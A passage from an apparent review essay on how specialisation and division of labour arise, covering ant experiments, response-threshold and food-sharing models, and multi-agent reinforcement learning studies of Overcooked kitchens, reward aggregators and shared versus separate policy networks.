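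### Ants that always found prey, and ants that never did

In a more direct experiment, reported in *Individual Experience Alone Can Generate Lasting Division of Labor in Ants*, Ravary and colleagues (2007) took workers that were alike in other respects and made some find prey on every foraging attempt while others failed every time. The successful ants remained keen to explore for food, while the others foraged less and less. One month later, the successful ants were still foraging, and the others had specialised in brood care.

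Lecoutey's doctoral thesis (2009), *Différenciation sociale et sa régulation au sein d'un clone*, which includes the article, identifies the species as the clonal raider ant, *Cerapachys biroi* (now *Ooceraea biroi*). Its workers reproduce without mating, so nestmates are genetically almost identical, and inherited differences in thresholds are unlikely to explain the split. The split lasted a month, so a temporary internal state or a momentary shortage is unlikely to explain it either.

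The result supports self-organisation in general better than it supports the equations of Theraulaz and colleagues. In those equations, an ant becomes more ready to forage simply by foraging. Both groups in the experiment went out to forage but differed in whether they found anything, so the equations would need a term for success. An ant that does more of what has worked is closer to an agent in reinforcement learning.

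The contrast between success on every trip and success on none is also far more extreme than most wild ants would face. The experiment shows that a difference in experience is enough to produce a lasting division of labour, but it does not show how often chance produces so large a difference in the wild.

Engineers have built a similar rule into robots. In *Division of Labour in a Group of Robots*, Labella, Dorigo and Deneubourg had a group of robots find and retrieve objects using a control system based on a model of ant foraging. Each robot adjusted a simple parameter using only local information. The group became more efficient, and some robots became active retrievers while others did not. The robots that were best at retrieving were more likely to become retrievers, although the controller did not explicitly compare their abilities. Small differences in ability can therefore influence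 how agents divide the work when success feeds back into behaviour, whereas under a rule that rewards practice alone, an early start matters as much as ability.

### Company, food and a settled workforce

Social influence, like practice, could cause identical individuals to specialise. Tokita and Tarnita (2020), in *Social influence and interaction bias can drive emergent behavioural specialization*, simulated groups in which an individual's thresholds change according to what the others it meets are doing. Everyone starts with a threshold of 50 for each of two tasks, on a scale from 0 to 100, and seeks out one other member of the group at each step. Meeting a partner who is doing one task lowers an individual's threshold for that task by 0.1 and raises its threshold for the other by 0.1. Working individuals are also slightly more likely, by a factor of 1.1, to meet others doing the same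 task. A group of 80 split into two subgroups, each very responsive to one task and barely responsive to the other.

The bias in who meets whom is essential. With the demand that Tokita and Tarnita assumed, about 32 of the 80 individuals are working on each task at any time. An individual on the first task can meet 32 others working on the second but only 31 working on the first, since it can't meet itself. If meetings were random, those on the other task would have slightly more influence. The bias has to exceed 32/31, or about 1.03, to reverse this, and the threshold is higher in smaller groups. The bias can arise without any preference. Nurses, for example, mostly meet other nurses because they work beside the larvae.

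Strong influence could prevent division of labour. When each meeting shifted the thresholds a lot, individuals responded more to one another than to the work that needed doing, and everyone ended up doing whichever task happened to be more popular. When individuals mostly met others doing different work, the group stayed uniform if these meetings made them more alike, but always split if the meetings made them less alike.

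Tokita and Tarnita got the idea from models of political polarisation, in which people who mostly talk to those who agree with them end up with more extreme opinions. They cite evidence that social spiders adjust their behaviour to that of their companions, but their own results come from simulation. They offer a way to recognise the process from the network of contacts. Distinct clusters formed along with specialisation when companions influenced each other's thresholds. When thresholds were fixed, individuals with middling thresholds mixed with both kinds of specialist, and no distinct clusters formed.

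In the food-sharing model of Kreider and colleagues, hungry animals go out to forage, and sharing food is enough to divide the group into foragers and nurses without any change in thresholds. A foraging trip takes 5 time steps, uses 5 units of nutrition and brings in 10. An animal that keeps all the food gains 5 units, which puts it well above the threshold, so it stays in. If it gives half to a nursing animal, its net gain is zero and it remains about as hungry as before. The nursing animal gets 5 units and uses them up over the 5 steps it takes to process the food, so its nutrition doesn't change either, and each animal keeps its role.

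Small departures from this balance have large effects. If nursing uses only 90% or 95% as much energy as foraging, a nursing animal gains a little each time it receives food, so it moves steadily further from the point at which it would have to forage. Kreider and colleagues found that this greatly strengthened the division of labour. It became complete when better-fed animals took a larger share of the food, even though none had any advantage at the start. Every version of the model included random errors in judging hunger, but without food sharing these errors produced no specialisation.

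Hunger can hardly explain why the ants that failed to find prey went out less, however. If those ants had eaten less, Kreider and colleagues' model would predict that they went out more. If the colony fed both groups equally well, the model would not explain why they differed. Another limitation is that the simulated animals nurse whenever they are not hungry, so the group can match its foraging to its appetite but cannot match its nursing to the number of young.

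A simulation by Netz and colleagues suggests that lasting specialisation may need even less. In one version, individuals choose whichever task the group is most short of and disregard their own skill. They changed tasks fewer than 1.5 times over a life of some 166 time steps, even though they reconsidered about every 5 steps and choosing at random between two tasks would have meant about 17 changes. Young individuals fill the gaps they find, and once the work is spread fairly evenly, they have no reason to switch until a death upsets the balance. The same individuals might therefore look like specialists in a stable group and generalists in one that often loses members.

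Location could have a similar effect. *Evolution of self-organized division of labor in a response threshold model* describes work by the biologist Brian Johnson, who showed that when tasks are unevenly distributed in space, workers can specialise in the short term without thresholds, because each keeps doing the nearest job.

All of these processes can produce consistent foragers and nurses, so observing a colony won't show which process is responsible. Kreider and colleagues propose giving all individuals the same level of nutrition and then moving them to new groups. An animal should tend to take up its old role again if that role came from a stable threshold, but not if it came from nutrition. The test would not distinguish inherited thresholds from those shaped by practice, because the animal brings both kinds to the new group.

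### Where fixed thresholds fail

Ulrich, Kawakatsu and colleagues (2021), in *Response thresholds alone cannot explain empirical patterns of division of labor*, tested the fixed-threshold model in 120 colonies of the clonal raider ant. They chose this species because they could control each colony's composition. Some colonies were pure, and others were half-and-half mixtures of two clonal lines (A and B), of workers aged about one month and three months, or of regular workers and larger ones called intercastes, which have more ovarioles (egg-producing tubes). Each colony had 8 or 16 workers and as many larvae. Cameras recorded the ants' positions about every 400 seconds, and the researchers used how widely an ant ranged as a proxy for whether it worked outside the nest or nursed.

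For two types of ant that differ only in their average threshold, the model predicts that all colonies will do the same amount of each task on average, because the stimulus settles only when a share $\delta/\alpha$ of the colony is at work, whatever the thresholds. It also predicts that the two types will behave more differently when mixed than when apart, since the type with the lower threshold takes work away from the other, and that mixed colonies will have more division of labour overall.

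The first prediction clearly failed. Pure colonies of line A spent more time at the nest than pure colonies of line B, and colonies of young workers spent more time there than colonies of old workers. The second prediction held only for body type. Regular workers and intercastes diverged when they lived together, but mixing ages made no detectable difference, and the two clonal lines behaved more alike when mixed than when apart. The third prediction held for age and body type, but about half of the comparisons in the clonal-line experiments showed no significant difference.

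Ulrich and colleagues kept the thresholds but also let types of worker differ in efficiency and larvae differ in how much care they demand. If a task has $\delta = 0.6$, a pure colony whose workers have an efficiency of 2 must spend 30% of its time on the task, while one whose workers have an efficiency of 4.5 must spend only about 13%. The first prediction therefore no longer follows. In a mixed colony, both types face the same stimulus. The less efficient workers let it rise higher than the efficient ones would on their own, so the efficient ones work more than they did in a pure colony and the others work less. Their behaviour converges, as it did in the clonal lines.

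In this model, differences in efficiency make workers more alike, whereas in Smith's account differences in productivity make them less alike. The ants respond to a shared need, and an ant that is good at a task satisfies the need sooner and stops. A skilled baker, by contrast, has a reason to bake more because he or she can sell the extra bread.

The expanded model reproduced every pattern found in the experiments, but only qualitatively. This is weaker support than it sounds, because the model can produce divergence, convergence or no change, depending on the mix of differences in threshold, which push the types apart, and differences in efficiency, which pull them together. Ulrich and colleagues describe their mechanisms as candidates and call for direct measurements of thresholds, efficiency and demand.

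The objection is narrower than the paper's title might suggest. The ants in the revised model still respond to local stimuli, with no manager and no social learning. The experiments tested what happens when ants that already differ live together, and the model held their thresholds constant. Ulrich and colleagues note that experience and social contact may change both thresholds and efficiency over time. Their results are therefore strong evidence against differences in fixed thresholds as a complete explanation, but much weaker evidence against the claim that practice, social contact or food can create a division of labour among identical ants.

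*Reappraising Social Insect Behavior through Aversive Responsiveness and Learning*, a study of honeybees, questions how response thresholds are usually understood. Guard bees responded only to the strongest electric shocks, and bees that collect nectar respond only to the most concentrated sugar solutions, whereas the usual account predicts that specialists respond to the weakest stimuli for their task. The study keeps threshold theory as a framework but argues that the relevant trait is how selective a bee is among stimulus strengths. On this view, a nectar forager that ignores weak solutions is selective about nectar, and an experimenter who took its high threshold for indifference would predict the wrong task for it.

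## The case that task and reward structure decide

Some researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning think agents specialise when it would be wasteful for all of them to do the same task side by side, whatever their skills. Two cooks who share one pot get in each other's way if each tries to make a whole soup. A second pot solves the problem without any change in their skills. Economists in Smith's tradition instead explain specialisation by the gain from concentrating on one trade, and many biologists explain it by how workers respond to unmet needs.

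Mieczkowski and colleagues contrast chefs in a fine restaurant, where one makes sauces and another roasts, with fry cooks, who work in parallel, each grilling and assembling whole orders. They think researchers in several fields too readily assume that specialists are better. In *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?*, Amir, Bettini and Prorok (2025) ask how a team's reward must depend on its members' efforts for them to benefit from behaving differently.

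### How much a second cook adds

Mieczkowski and colleagues start from Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to estimate how much faster a program will run on several processors. Suppose a fraction $f$ of the program can run in parallel and becomes $s$ times as fast. The running time falls from 1 to $(1-f) + f/s$, and the speed-up is 1 divided by that. If half of the program has to run in sequence, no number of processors can make it more than twice as fast.

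For a job with several subtasks, the sum has more terms. Let $f_i$ be the share of the total time that subtask $i$ takes, and $s_i$ the factor by which one more agent speeds it up. Subtask $i$ now takes $f_i/s_i$, so the speed-up for the whole job is

$$S = \frac{1}{\sum_i f_i/s_i}, \qquad s_i = \frac{\min(N, B_i)}{\min(N-1, B_i)}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of agents including the new one, and $B_i$ is the number that can work on subtask $i$ at the same time. Mieczkowski and colleagues call $S$ the task parallelizability and expect agents to specialise more when it is low.

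Take a kitchen in which work at the pot takes half the time. With one pot, a second cook doesn't speed up that half at all ($s = 1$) but doubles the speed of the rest ($s = 2$):

$$S = \frac{1}{0.5/1 + 0.5/2} = 1.33.$$

Both cooks finish preparing their ingredients at the same time, and then one has to wait for the pot. With two pots, $S = 1/(0.25+0.25) = 2$. A third cook in the two-pot kitchen would multiply output by only 1.2, because both pots are already in use. The formula therefore predicts that a group will have more reason to specialise as it grows, if the equipment stays the same.

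$S$ describes only the generalists, however. In the one-pot kitchen, one cook could do all the pot work while the other did everything else. Each would spend half as long on a soup as a lone cook does, so if handovers took no time, together they would make soups twice as fast, compared with 1.33 times as fast for the generalists. In the two-pot kitchen, specialists and generalists would both reach 2. The generalists would do better there if pot work took three quarters of the time, because the cook at the pot would then hold up the other and limit the specialists to 1.33.

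Even with one pot, the cooks don't have to specialise. They could start half a soup apart, so that one fetches and serves while the other is at the pot, and then swap. The pot would always be in use, and they would again work twice as fast as a lone cook, even though each does every job. Mieczkowski and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out generalists who swap jobs like this, because Amdahl's law treats subtasks as steps that don't overlap. They also assume that agents lose nothing by switching between subtasks, and in that case taking turns works as well as specialising. A shortage of pots explains why two cooks should do different things at any given moment, but something else, such as the time it takes to walk across the kitchen, has to explain why each should keep the same job all day.

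### The kitchen experiments

Mieczkowski and colleagues tested their prediction in Overcooked. They estimated the share of time for each subtask from walking distances, allowing ten time steps for cooking. They identified narrow passages by counting how many shortest routes ran through them. Two independent agents trained together in each kitchen for ten million time steps. The agents shared the reward for soups and, for the first quarter of training, got extra rewards for useful steps such as adding an onion to the pot.

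The first experiment covered 3,200 combinations of floor plan, equipment and recipe. The researchers trained five pairs of agents for each combination and analysed the most successful pair. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two cooks was usually extreme, above 0.9 in 49% of cases and below 0.1 in 22%. The divergence averaged 0.77 in kitchens with one pot and 0.57 in kitchens with two, while extra bowls or serving stations made no difference. It also rose from 0.61 in the least congested kitchens to 0.86 in the most congested.

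Agents also specialised more when the soup had two or three ingredients than when it had one, but the variety of ingredients seems to have mattered more than the number. Average specialisation was 0.56 for soups of one onion, 0.65 for two onions and 0.59 for three, but 0.82 and 0.77 for the two recipes that included a tomato. Part of the increase with tomatoes may come from the measure, which counts handling onions and handling tomatoes as different actions and so gives the agents another way to differ.

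Across the 14 floor plans, the average correlation between predicted parallelizability and specialisation was −0.49. It was as strong as −0.70 in one plan but not statistically significant in three. A statistical classifier that used $S$ to predict whether a pair would specialise was right 74% of the time, but guessing "specialist" every time would have done just as well, because about 75% of the pairs were specialists. The predictions were still somewhat informative, since 93% of the pairs labelled specialists were specialists and 46% of those labelled generalists were generalists.

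In the second experiment, all kitchens were 5×5 grids. The correlation strengthened to −0.67 and the classifier's accuracy rose to 91%, though the detailed figures are consistent with a test set of only eleven cases and one error. The number of pots again had a large effect, with an average divergence of 0.68 for one pot and 0.28 for two. The floor plan had a less consistent effect. Five of the six plans had average divergences between 0.30 and 0.40, while the one with a long divider averaged 0.75.

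Since the researchers built the kitchens themselves, these results are good evidence that a shortage of pots causes agents to specialise. They are weaker evidence for the formula as a whole, which is supposed to combine pots, passages and recipes into one number.

### Specialists where generalists would do better

In the first experiment, agents also specialised more when the kitchen was larger, even after the researchers controlled for pots and passages. In the third experiment, the researchers therefore enlarged the kitchen in seven steps without changing the best way to cook. In one condition the added space gave the agents more to explore, and in the other it only enlarged what they observed.

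For three-onion soup, the best strategy was for both cooks to make whole soups. Pairs in the smallest kitchen had an average divergence of 0.31 and an average reward of 13.7. In the largest kitchen with more to explore, pairs were more specialised but much less successful, with a divergence of 0.75 and a reward of 6.7. When the extra space only enlarged what the agents observed, the reward fell by about as much, but specialisation showed no clear trend. For one-onion soup, the divergence rose from 0.75 to 1 as the agents had more to explore, while the reward hardly changed.

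The trend for three-onion soup is fragile. It rests on seven kitchen sizes and only just reached statistical significance, and at some sizes three or four of the ten training runs produced no usable behaviour. Still, Mieczkowski and colleagues offer a plausible explanation: an agent has less to learn if it sticks to a few routes and stations. This resembles Rosen's argument that specialists save on the fixed cost of learning.

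The finding counts against the strongest version of the view that the task decides. Structure may determine which arrangement would be best, but agents can settle on another because it is easier to find. Here they got stuck as specialists, whereas in the two-good model of exchange, learning in small steps could leave agents stuck as generalists although both would gain by specialising. So the fact that a trained team has divided its work doesn't show that doing so was best.

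Mieczkowski and colleagues also note that their model ignores the effort of coordinating, which grows as agents are added and could disrupt the simple relation between parallelizability and specialisation. They add that the model assumes all agents are equally capable, although differences in skill are another reason to specialise.

### Rewards that pay agents to differ

The cooks earned their reward in the same way in every kitchen. Amir and colleagues leave the surroundings aside at first and vary the reward. In their model, each of $N$ agents has one unit of effort to divide among $M$ tasks, and $r_{ij}$ is the effort that agent $i$ puts into task $j$. An inner aggregator $T$ turns all the efforts on one task into a score for that task. An outer aggregator $U$ then turns the task scores into the reward for the team:

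$$R = U\big(T(r_{11},\dots,r_{N1}),\ \dots,\ T(r_{1M},\dots,r_{NM})\big).$$

An aggregator can be, for example, a sum, an average, a maximum or a minimum. If the task is to find a lost object, the inner aggregator might be the maximum, because one good searcher is enough. If a team fails whenever any of its tasks fails, the outer aggregator is the minimum. More effort never lowers a score, and the score doesn't depend on which agent supplies the effort.

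The heterogeneity gain is the best reward of a team whose members may differ, minus the best reward of a team whose members must all divide their effort in the same way:

$$\Delta R = R_{\text{het}} - R_{\text{hom}}.$$

Suppose there are two agents and two tasks. Each task's score is the maximum effort any agent puts into it, and the team's score is the minimum of the two task scores. If each agent puts all its effort into a different task, the team scores 1. If both agents put $c$ into the first task and $1-c$ into the second, the tasks score $c$ and $1-c$, so the team scores at most 0.5. The heterogeneity gain is therefore 0.5.

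The general results depend on a property called Schur-convexity. An aggregator is Schur-convex if shifting some of a fixed total of effort on one task from an agent that contributes less to one that contributes more never lowers the score, and Schur-concave if the shift never raises it. When the efforts of two agents change from (0.5, 0.5) to (1, 0), the maximum, which is Schur-convex, rises from 0.5 to 1, and the minimum, which is Schur-concave, falls from 0.5 to 0. The average, which is both, stays at 0.5.

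Amir and colleagues prove three theorems:

1. If uneven effort always raises the score of a task, and a higher score on any task always raises the team's reward, the heterogeneity gain is positive. The only exception is when identical agents do best by putting all their effort into a single task.
2. If the inner aggregator is Schur-concave, the gain is zero.
3. Suppose that no task score is negative, that a task without any effort scores zero, and that the scores add up to the same total however the agents spread their effort. If the reward then always rises when the scores become more uneven, the gain is again zero.

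The proof of the first theorem works by redistributing effort among the agents while keeping the total for each task the same. Suppose three identical agents each put two thirds of their effort into task A and one third into task B. If two of them worked only on A and the third only on B, each task would receive the same total effort from fewer agents, so both scores would rise. The second proof works by evening out the agents' efforts on each task, which cannot lower any score. In the third case, the team does best by putting all its effort into one task, and identical agents can do that as well as any others.

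The economists' gain from practice fits the first theorem. If an agent's output is its effort to the power 1.2, two agents that each put half their effort into a task produce about 0.87 units together, while one agent that puts in all its effort produces 1. A task that needs only one agent has the same property even if nobody improves with practice.

Some rewards built from minimums and maximums don't meet the conditions of the first theorem, so Amir and colleagues worked these cases out separately. With two agents and two tasks, the gains are:

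| What counts within a task | What counts across tasks | Gain if agents can split their effort | Gain if each agent must pick one task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest effort | Lowest score | 0.5 | 1 |
| Highest effort | Average score | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average effort | Lowest score | 0 | 0.5 |
| Average effort | Average score | 0 | 0 |
| Lowest effort | Any of the three | 0 | 0 |
| Any of the three | Highest score | 0 | 0 |

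In the third row, whether specialising helps depends on whether agents can split their effort. Two agents that each split their time evenly between the tasks do as well as two specialists. If each agent has to choose one task, identical agents choose the same one and leave the other undone.

Amir and colleagues also apply the analysis to familiar games. In a team version of Colonel Blotto, several colonels spread their troops over a number of battlefields, and only the total at each battlefield counts. Two colonels who each send half an army do as well as one who sends a whole army, so the team gains nothing from different strategies. In a foraging game where one agent is enough to pick up an item, different behaviour helps because agents that all behave alike crowd around the same item instead of collecting several at once.

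### Trained teams

To test whether learning agents would realise these gains, Amir and colleagues compared teams in which each agent had its own neural network with teams that shared one network. They began with a one-step game in which agents observe nothing and choose their efforts. With four agents, four tasks and divisible effort, the predicted gain is 0.75 when each task is scored by the highest effort put into it and the team is rewarded by either the lowest or the average task score. The trained teams reached 0.69 and 0.72. When each agent had to pick one task, the gains matched the predictions exactly.

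With eight agents and eight tasks, two of the values predicted to be zero were negative, one of them −0.75. Under those rewards, the agents all had to pick the same task, and agents with separate networks took longer to agree on one. Separate networks can be a disadvantage when agents must all make the same choice and training time is limited.

In Multi-goal-capture, agents move around a plane, and their effort towards a goal depends on how close they are to it. When each task's score was the highest effort by any agent and the reward was the lowest task score, agents with separate networks went to different goals, while agents with a shared network went to the midpoint between the goals. The gain from using separate networks was 0.21. It was 0.12 when the reward was the average task score instead, and close to zero or negative for the other combinations.

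In the tag experiment, two learning chasers pursued two escapees that followed fixed rules. When the team earned a reward only after catching both escapees, the gain was 3.47. The theory also predicts a gain when the reward is averaged over the escapees, but the measured gain was 0.36 with a standard deviation of 1.44, which is too uncertain to support the prediction. In a larger game with eight chasers and three escapees, the averaged reward gave a gain of −0.99, again with a wide spread.

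The football experiment tested whether the theory still helps when it covers only part of the reward. Two learning agents played against one opponent that followed fixed rules, and earned a reward for moving the ball towards the goal and keeping the opponent away from it. Amir and colleagues added a second reward for getting close to the ball and to the opponent. Teams with separate networks did better by 1.76 when the added reward was set by the weaker of these two tasks and each task needed only one agent. They did no better when the added reward was an average of averages.

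Finally, Amir and colleagues wrote an algorithm that adjusts the reward to widen the gap between the two kinds of team. In Multi-goal-capture, it started from plain averages at both levels and moved the inner aggregator towards the maximum and the outer one towards the minimum, as the theory predicts. It did the same when started from the opposite extreme.

Amir and colleagues, however, gave agents with a shared network a sensor that detected nearby teammates. As they increased the sensor's range, the advantage of separate networks disappeared, because agents that could sense each other went to different goals despite sharing a network. The reward still favoured different behaviour. The experiments measure what a team gains from separate networks, which equals the gain from behaving differently only if agents with a shared network cannot tell their situations apart.

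### Doing different things and keeping different jobs

Both accounts show that agents can do better by spreading out, even when they are equally skilled. In a kitchen with one pot, a second cook adds nothing at the pot. Similarly, a second agent adds nothing to a task when only the highest effort on it counts. The accounts complement each other because Mieczkowski and colleagues varied the surroundings and kept the reward the same, while Amir and colleagues mostly varied the reward and leave open how the surroundings affect the gain from spreading out.

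But one study measures how differently two agents behaved over a whole run (the Jensen–Shannon divergence), while the other measures how much more reward a team can earn when its agents are free to differ (the heterogeneity gain). The cooks who made one-onion soup became more specialised in larger kitchens without earning more.

The gain can also be positive when the divergence is zero. Two agents in Multi-goal-capture could stand at different goals and occasionally swap places. They would earn nearly as much as two specialists, but each would spend half its time at each goal over the whole run, so a divergence calculated from those times would be zero. A positive gain shows that agents earn more by doing different things at the same moment. For a lasting division of labour, swapping must also reduce their reward, as it does in this game, where agents lose reward while they travel.

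### Accelerating returns in biology

Biologists who study cells and animal societies have arrived at a condition much like the first theorem. According to Cooper, Frost and colleagues (2021), in *The evolution of division of labour in structured and unstructured groups*, they long held that division of labour evolves only if the returns from specialising accelerate, so that twice the effort yields more than twice the result. Kramer and Kümmerli (2021), in *Losing out to improve group fitness*, trace the idea to Smith, but the reasons Cooper and colleagues give for accelerating returns have little to do with practice. In the group of algae that includes *Volvox*, a cell must grow a great deal before it can reproduce at all, because it has to reach the size of a daughter colony. In cyanobacteria, photosynthesis releases oxygen, which destroys the enzymes that fix nitrogen, so the two tasks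 are hard to combine in one cell.

Factors other than accelerating returns also affect whether division of labour emerges. Cooper and West (2018), in *Division of labour and the evolution of extreme specialization*, found in their model that large efficiency benefits and little conflict within the group usually favour division of labour, but not always. Rueffler, Hermisson and Wagner (2012), in *Evolution of functional specialization and division of labor*, described how it can also arise when individuals occupy positions that suit them to different tasks, or when one individual's specialisation makes another's more valuable. Yanni, Jacobeen and colleagues (2020), in *Topological constraints in early multicellularity favor reproductive division of labor*, showed that cells can evolve to divide helping and reproducing between them even when the returns from specialising diminish.

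A two-cell version of Cooper and colleagues' model shows how this is possible. Each cell puts a share $z$ of its effort into helping and the rest into reproduction. It gives away a fraction $\lambda$ of the help it produces and keeps the remainder. Its fitness is its reproductive effort multiplied by the help it receives, including its own. Two generalists do best with $z = 0.5$, which gives each a fitness of $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$ and the pair a total of 0.5. If one cell only helps and the other only reproduces, the helper has no offspring and the other cell has a fitness of $1 \times \lambda$. Specialising is therefore better whenever a helper gives away more than half of the help it produces, even though help increases only in proportion to effort.

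The second theorem of Amir and colleagues assumes that the reward depends only on a separate score for each task, so it does not apply to the two-cell model. In that model it also matters who receives the help, since help is worth more to a cell that puts all its effort into reproduction. Help is additive, and an additive score is Schur-concave, so the theorem would rule out division of labour if it were applied here. The curvature test can therefore miss a gain when one agent's work makes a particular partner more productive.

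The cells also have to coordinate. Suppose each is equally likely to become a helper or a reproducer, at random. Half the time they take the same role and both fail, because two helpers have no offspring and two reproducers receive no help. The average fitness of the pair is then $\lambda/2$, which never exceeds the 0.5 that two generalists achieve. Similarly, Cooper and colleagues found that when cells in larger groups took on roles at random, only accelerating returns could favour division of labour. Cells in a branching group could use their position as a cue, because some have three neighbours and others only two. In Multi-goal-capture, agents with a shared network had no such cue until they could sense where their teammates were.

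## The case that the learners' networks decide

In many teams of artificial agents, all the agents share one neural network. Each agent feeds in its own observations and acts on the output. When two agents observe the same thing, the network gives both the same probability for every action, so they can't arrange for one to go to the pot while the other fetches onions. Some researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning therefore think that the design of the agents' networks determines whether roles form. Agents that have no way of becoming different cannot divide their labour, even when doing so would benefit them. In the cooking study by Mieczkowski and colleagues, each agent learned its own policy, and on this view the agents could hardly have specialised if they had shared one.

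### One set of weights for every agent

Parameter sharing means using one set of network weights for several agents. *Parameter Sharing For Heterogeneous Agents in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Terry, Grammel and colleagues, 2020) traces it to Ming Tan (1993), and its use with deep neural networks to Gupta and colleagues (2017) and Chu and Ye (2017). *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2022) reports that most methods that directly adjust cooperating agents' policies rely on it.

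The main advantage of a shared network is that it learns from every agent's experience. If ten agents each act 1,000 times, a shared network learns from 10,000 actions, while ten separate networks learn from 1,000 each. Christianos, Papoudakis and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective Parameter Sharing*, imagine robots that run a restaurant, where it would be wasteful for every cook to learn separately how to chop ingredients. Sharing a network also leaves far fewer weights to train. Christianos and colleagues worked with teams of up to 200 agents and found it infeasible to train 200 separate networks.

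Sharing often works well, too. Kuba, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, note that methods with shared weights win every battle on most maps of a standard test based on the video game StarCraft, even on maps where the team contains different kinds of unit. But they also point out that sharing amounts to a constraint on the agents' weights,

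$$\theta^1 = \theta^2 = \dots = \theta^n,$$

which forces all of them to have the same policy. They can still act differently, because their observations may differ and a policy may choose at random. Li, Pan and Zhang (2024), in *Kaleidoscope*, illustrate the danger with a simulated hunt in which all the predators chase the same prey and ignore another.

### Picking different tasks with the same policy

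Suppose that $N$ agents face $N$ tasks and succeed only if each picks a different one. They choose at the same moment, they all observe the same thing, and they share a policy that picks task $a$ with probability $p_a$. There are $N!$ ways to give each agent its own task, and each of these comes up with probability $p_1p_2\cdots p_N$. That product is largest when all the probabilities equal $1/N$, so

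$$P(\text{success}) = N!\;p_1p_2\cdots p_N \;\le\; \frac{N!}{N^N}.$$

Two agents that share a policy succeed at most half the time, and four succeed at most 9.4% of the time ($24/256$). Agents with separate policies could succeed every time, since each could always pick its own task. Even when agents with a shared policy succeed, they have no lasting division of labour, because over many rounds each does every task equally often.

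Fu and colleagues prove the two-agent case, which they call the XOR game. If both agents choose the first action with probability $\alpha$, they earn $2\alpha(1-\alpha)$ on average, which never exceeds 0.5. Fu and colleagues also prove that agents with separate policies can learn to earn the full reward of 1.

The difference comes from how the agents learn in this game. Suppose both start at $\alpha = 0.5$ and a random fluctuation moves one of them to 0.6. If they have separate policies, the other agent now earns more by choosing the first action less often, and when it does, its partner earns more by choosing that action more often. The difference grows until each agent settles on a different action. If they share a policy, the fluctuation moves both of them to 0.6, their reward falls from 0.5 to 0.48, and learning returns them to 0.5. Accidental differences also grew into a division of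 labour in the ant model of Theraulaz and colleagues, but there each ant had its own thresholds, so an accident could change one ant's thresholds without changing the others'.

Kuba and colleagues published a more general result. In their game, an even number $n$ of agents each choose 0 or 1. The team earns 1 if the first half of the agents choose 0 and the second half choose 1, or the reverse, and nothing otherwise. With a shared policy, the best they can do is

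$$\frac{J^*_{\text{share}}}{J^*} = \frac{2}{2^n},$$

where $J^*$ is the best reward without sharing. The ratio halves with every additional agent, so the loss from sharing grows exponentially worse. This is a different game from the one with $N$ tasks, although the two coincide for two agents, and in both of them the chance of success shrinks roughly exponentially.

How serious this is depends on the reward. Kuba and colleagues' game accepts only two of the many ways to split a team in half. If any even split counted, ten agents tossing coins would succeed 25% of the time instead of 0.2%. Both games also pay nothing for a near miss. Tessera, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *HyperMARL*, use a gentler game, in which an agent that shares its action with others gets a fraction of the reward. They prove that two agents with a shared policy and no IDs can earn at most 0.75 each, out of a possible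 1. With $N$ agents, the average payoff in their game equals the share of tasks that at least one agent has picked, and choosing at random achieves $1-(1-1/N)^N$:

| Agents | Every task needs its own agent | Kuba and colleagues' game | Average payoff in Tessera and colleagues' game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| 4 | 9.4% | 12.5% | 68% |
| 8 | 0.24% | 0.78% | 66% |

The figure in the last column never drops below 63%, however large the team. The exponential loss is therefore a worst case that applies only when the work fails entirely if one task is left undone. A team that earns something for each task it covers loses about a third of its reward by sharing a policy.

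### Ways for agents to become different

The argument requires that the agents have the same weights, receive the same inputs and choose at the same time. Relaxing any one of these conditions can break the tie.

The usual remedy is an agent ID, a label added to each agent's input. With three agents, the labels might be (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1). Terry and colleagues credit papers from 2016 and 2017 with introducing the technique, and prove that it removes the restriction in principle. Let $\pi_i(o,a)$ be the probability with which agent $i$ should take action $a$ after observing $o$. A single policy can reproduce all of these at once by setting

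$$\pi\big((o,i),a\big) = \pi_i(o,a).$$

No two agents present the same input, so the shared policy can treat each one separately. The proof holds for any set of roles that the network is large enough to represent.

However, an ID attaches the role to the label. If robots swap labels, they also swap jobs. Thakur and Singhal (2026), in *Permutation Robustness Is Not Enough*, study this in transformers, networks that can process a whole team's observations together. They consider it a fault if a robot's behaviour depends on its place in the list. But in their small navigation experiments, training the network to ignore the order tended to make all the robots choose the same action. A network that ignores order completely must treat two robots with identical observations identically, even though it sees the entire team.

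Agents that share a network can take different roles without an ID if their observations differ. The network can send the cook nearer the pot to it, much as Amir and colleagues' agents went to different goals once they could sense each other. But a role that depends on an agent's position lasts only while the agent stays in that position, so cooks who swap places also swap roles.

Agents can also differ in what they can physically do. Yu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Global Parameter-sharing in Physically Heterogeneous Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, give a shared network a list of all actions that any agent can take, and block those that a given type cannot take. They argue that this restores the best possible reward in an example with two types of agent. The method does separate the two types, but agents of the same type still have identical policies, so they would need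 some further cue to choose different actions, as the example requires.

Memory is another exception, because it lets identical agents become different through experience. Suppose the two agents in the XOR game play repeatedly, and each chooses at random until the team earns a reward, then repeats its last choice. They take two rounds on average to choose differently, and from then on each sticks to its own action. Four agents with four tasks would need about eleven rounds. A shared network can learn such a rule if its input includes what the agent has done before, as it does in the policies that Tessera and colleagues define. Theraulaz and colleagues' ants also all followed one rule, and each ant's thresholds served as its memory. The rule must involve chance, though. If identical agents always take the action that the network rates highest, they do the same thing, get the same result and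 never acquire different histories.

The agents can also choose in turn. Fu and colleagues describe policies in which each agent sees the choices of those before it, so the second agent in the XOR game can take the action that the first did not. This requires the agents to communicate their choices reliably at every step.

Separate weights are the most direct solution, but they don't guarantee success. Two agents that both pick task A may each discover that B would be better, and if both switch at once, they are no better off. Kuba and colleagues analyse how updates that would each help alone can do harm together, and propose that agents update one after another. The training method can also be an obstacle. In value decomposition, a popular method, each agent learns a score for each of its actions, and the team's best plan must be the one in which every agent takes its highest-scoring action.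 The XOR game has two equally good plans. If an agent scores one action higher, the plan in which it takes the other action looks inferior, and if it scores both equally, good and bad plans look alike. Fu and colleagues prove that no set of scores can represent the game correctly, whether or not the agents share weights.

### Interference between roles

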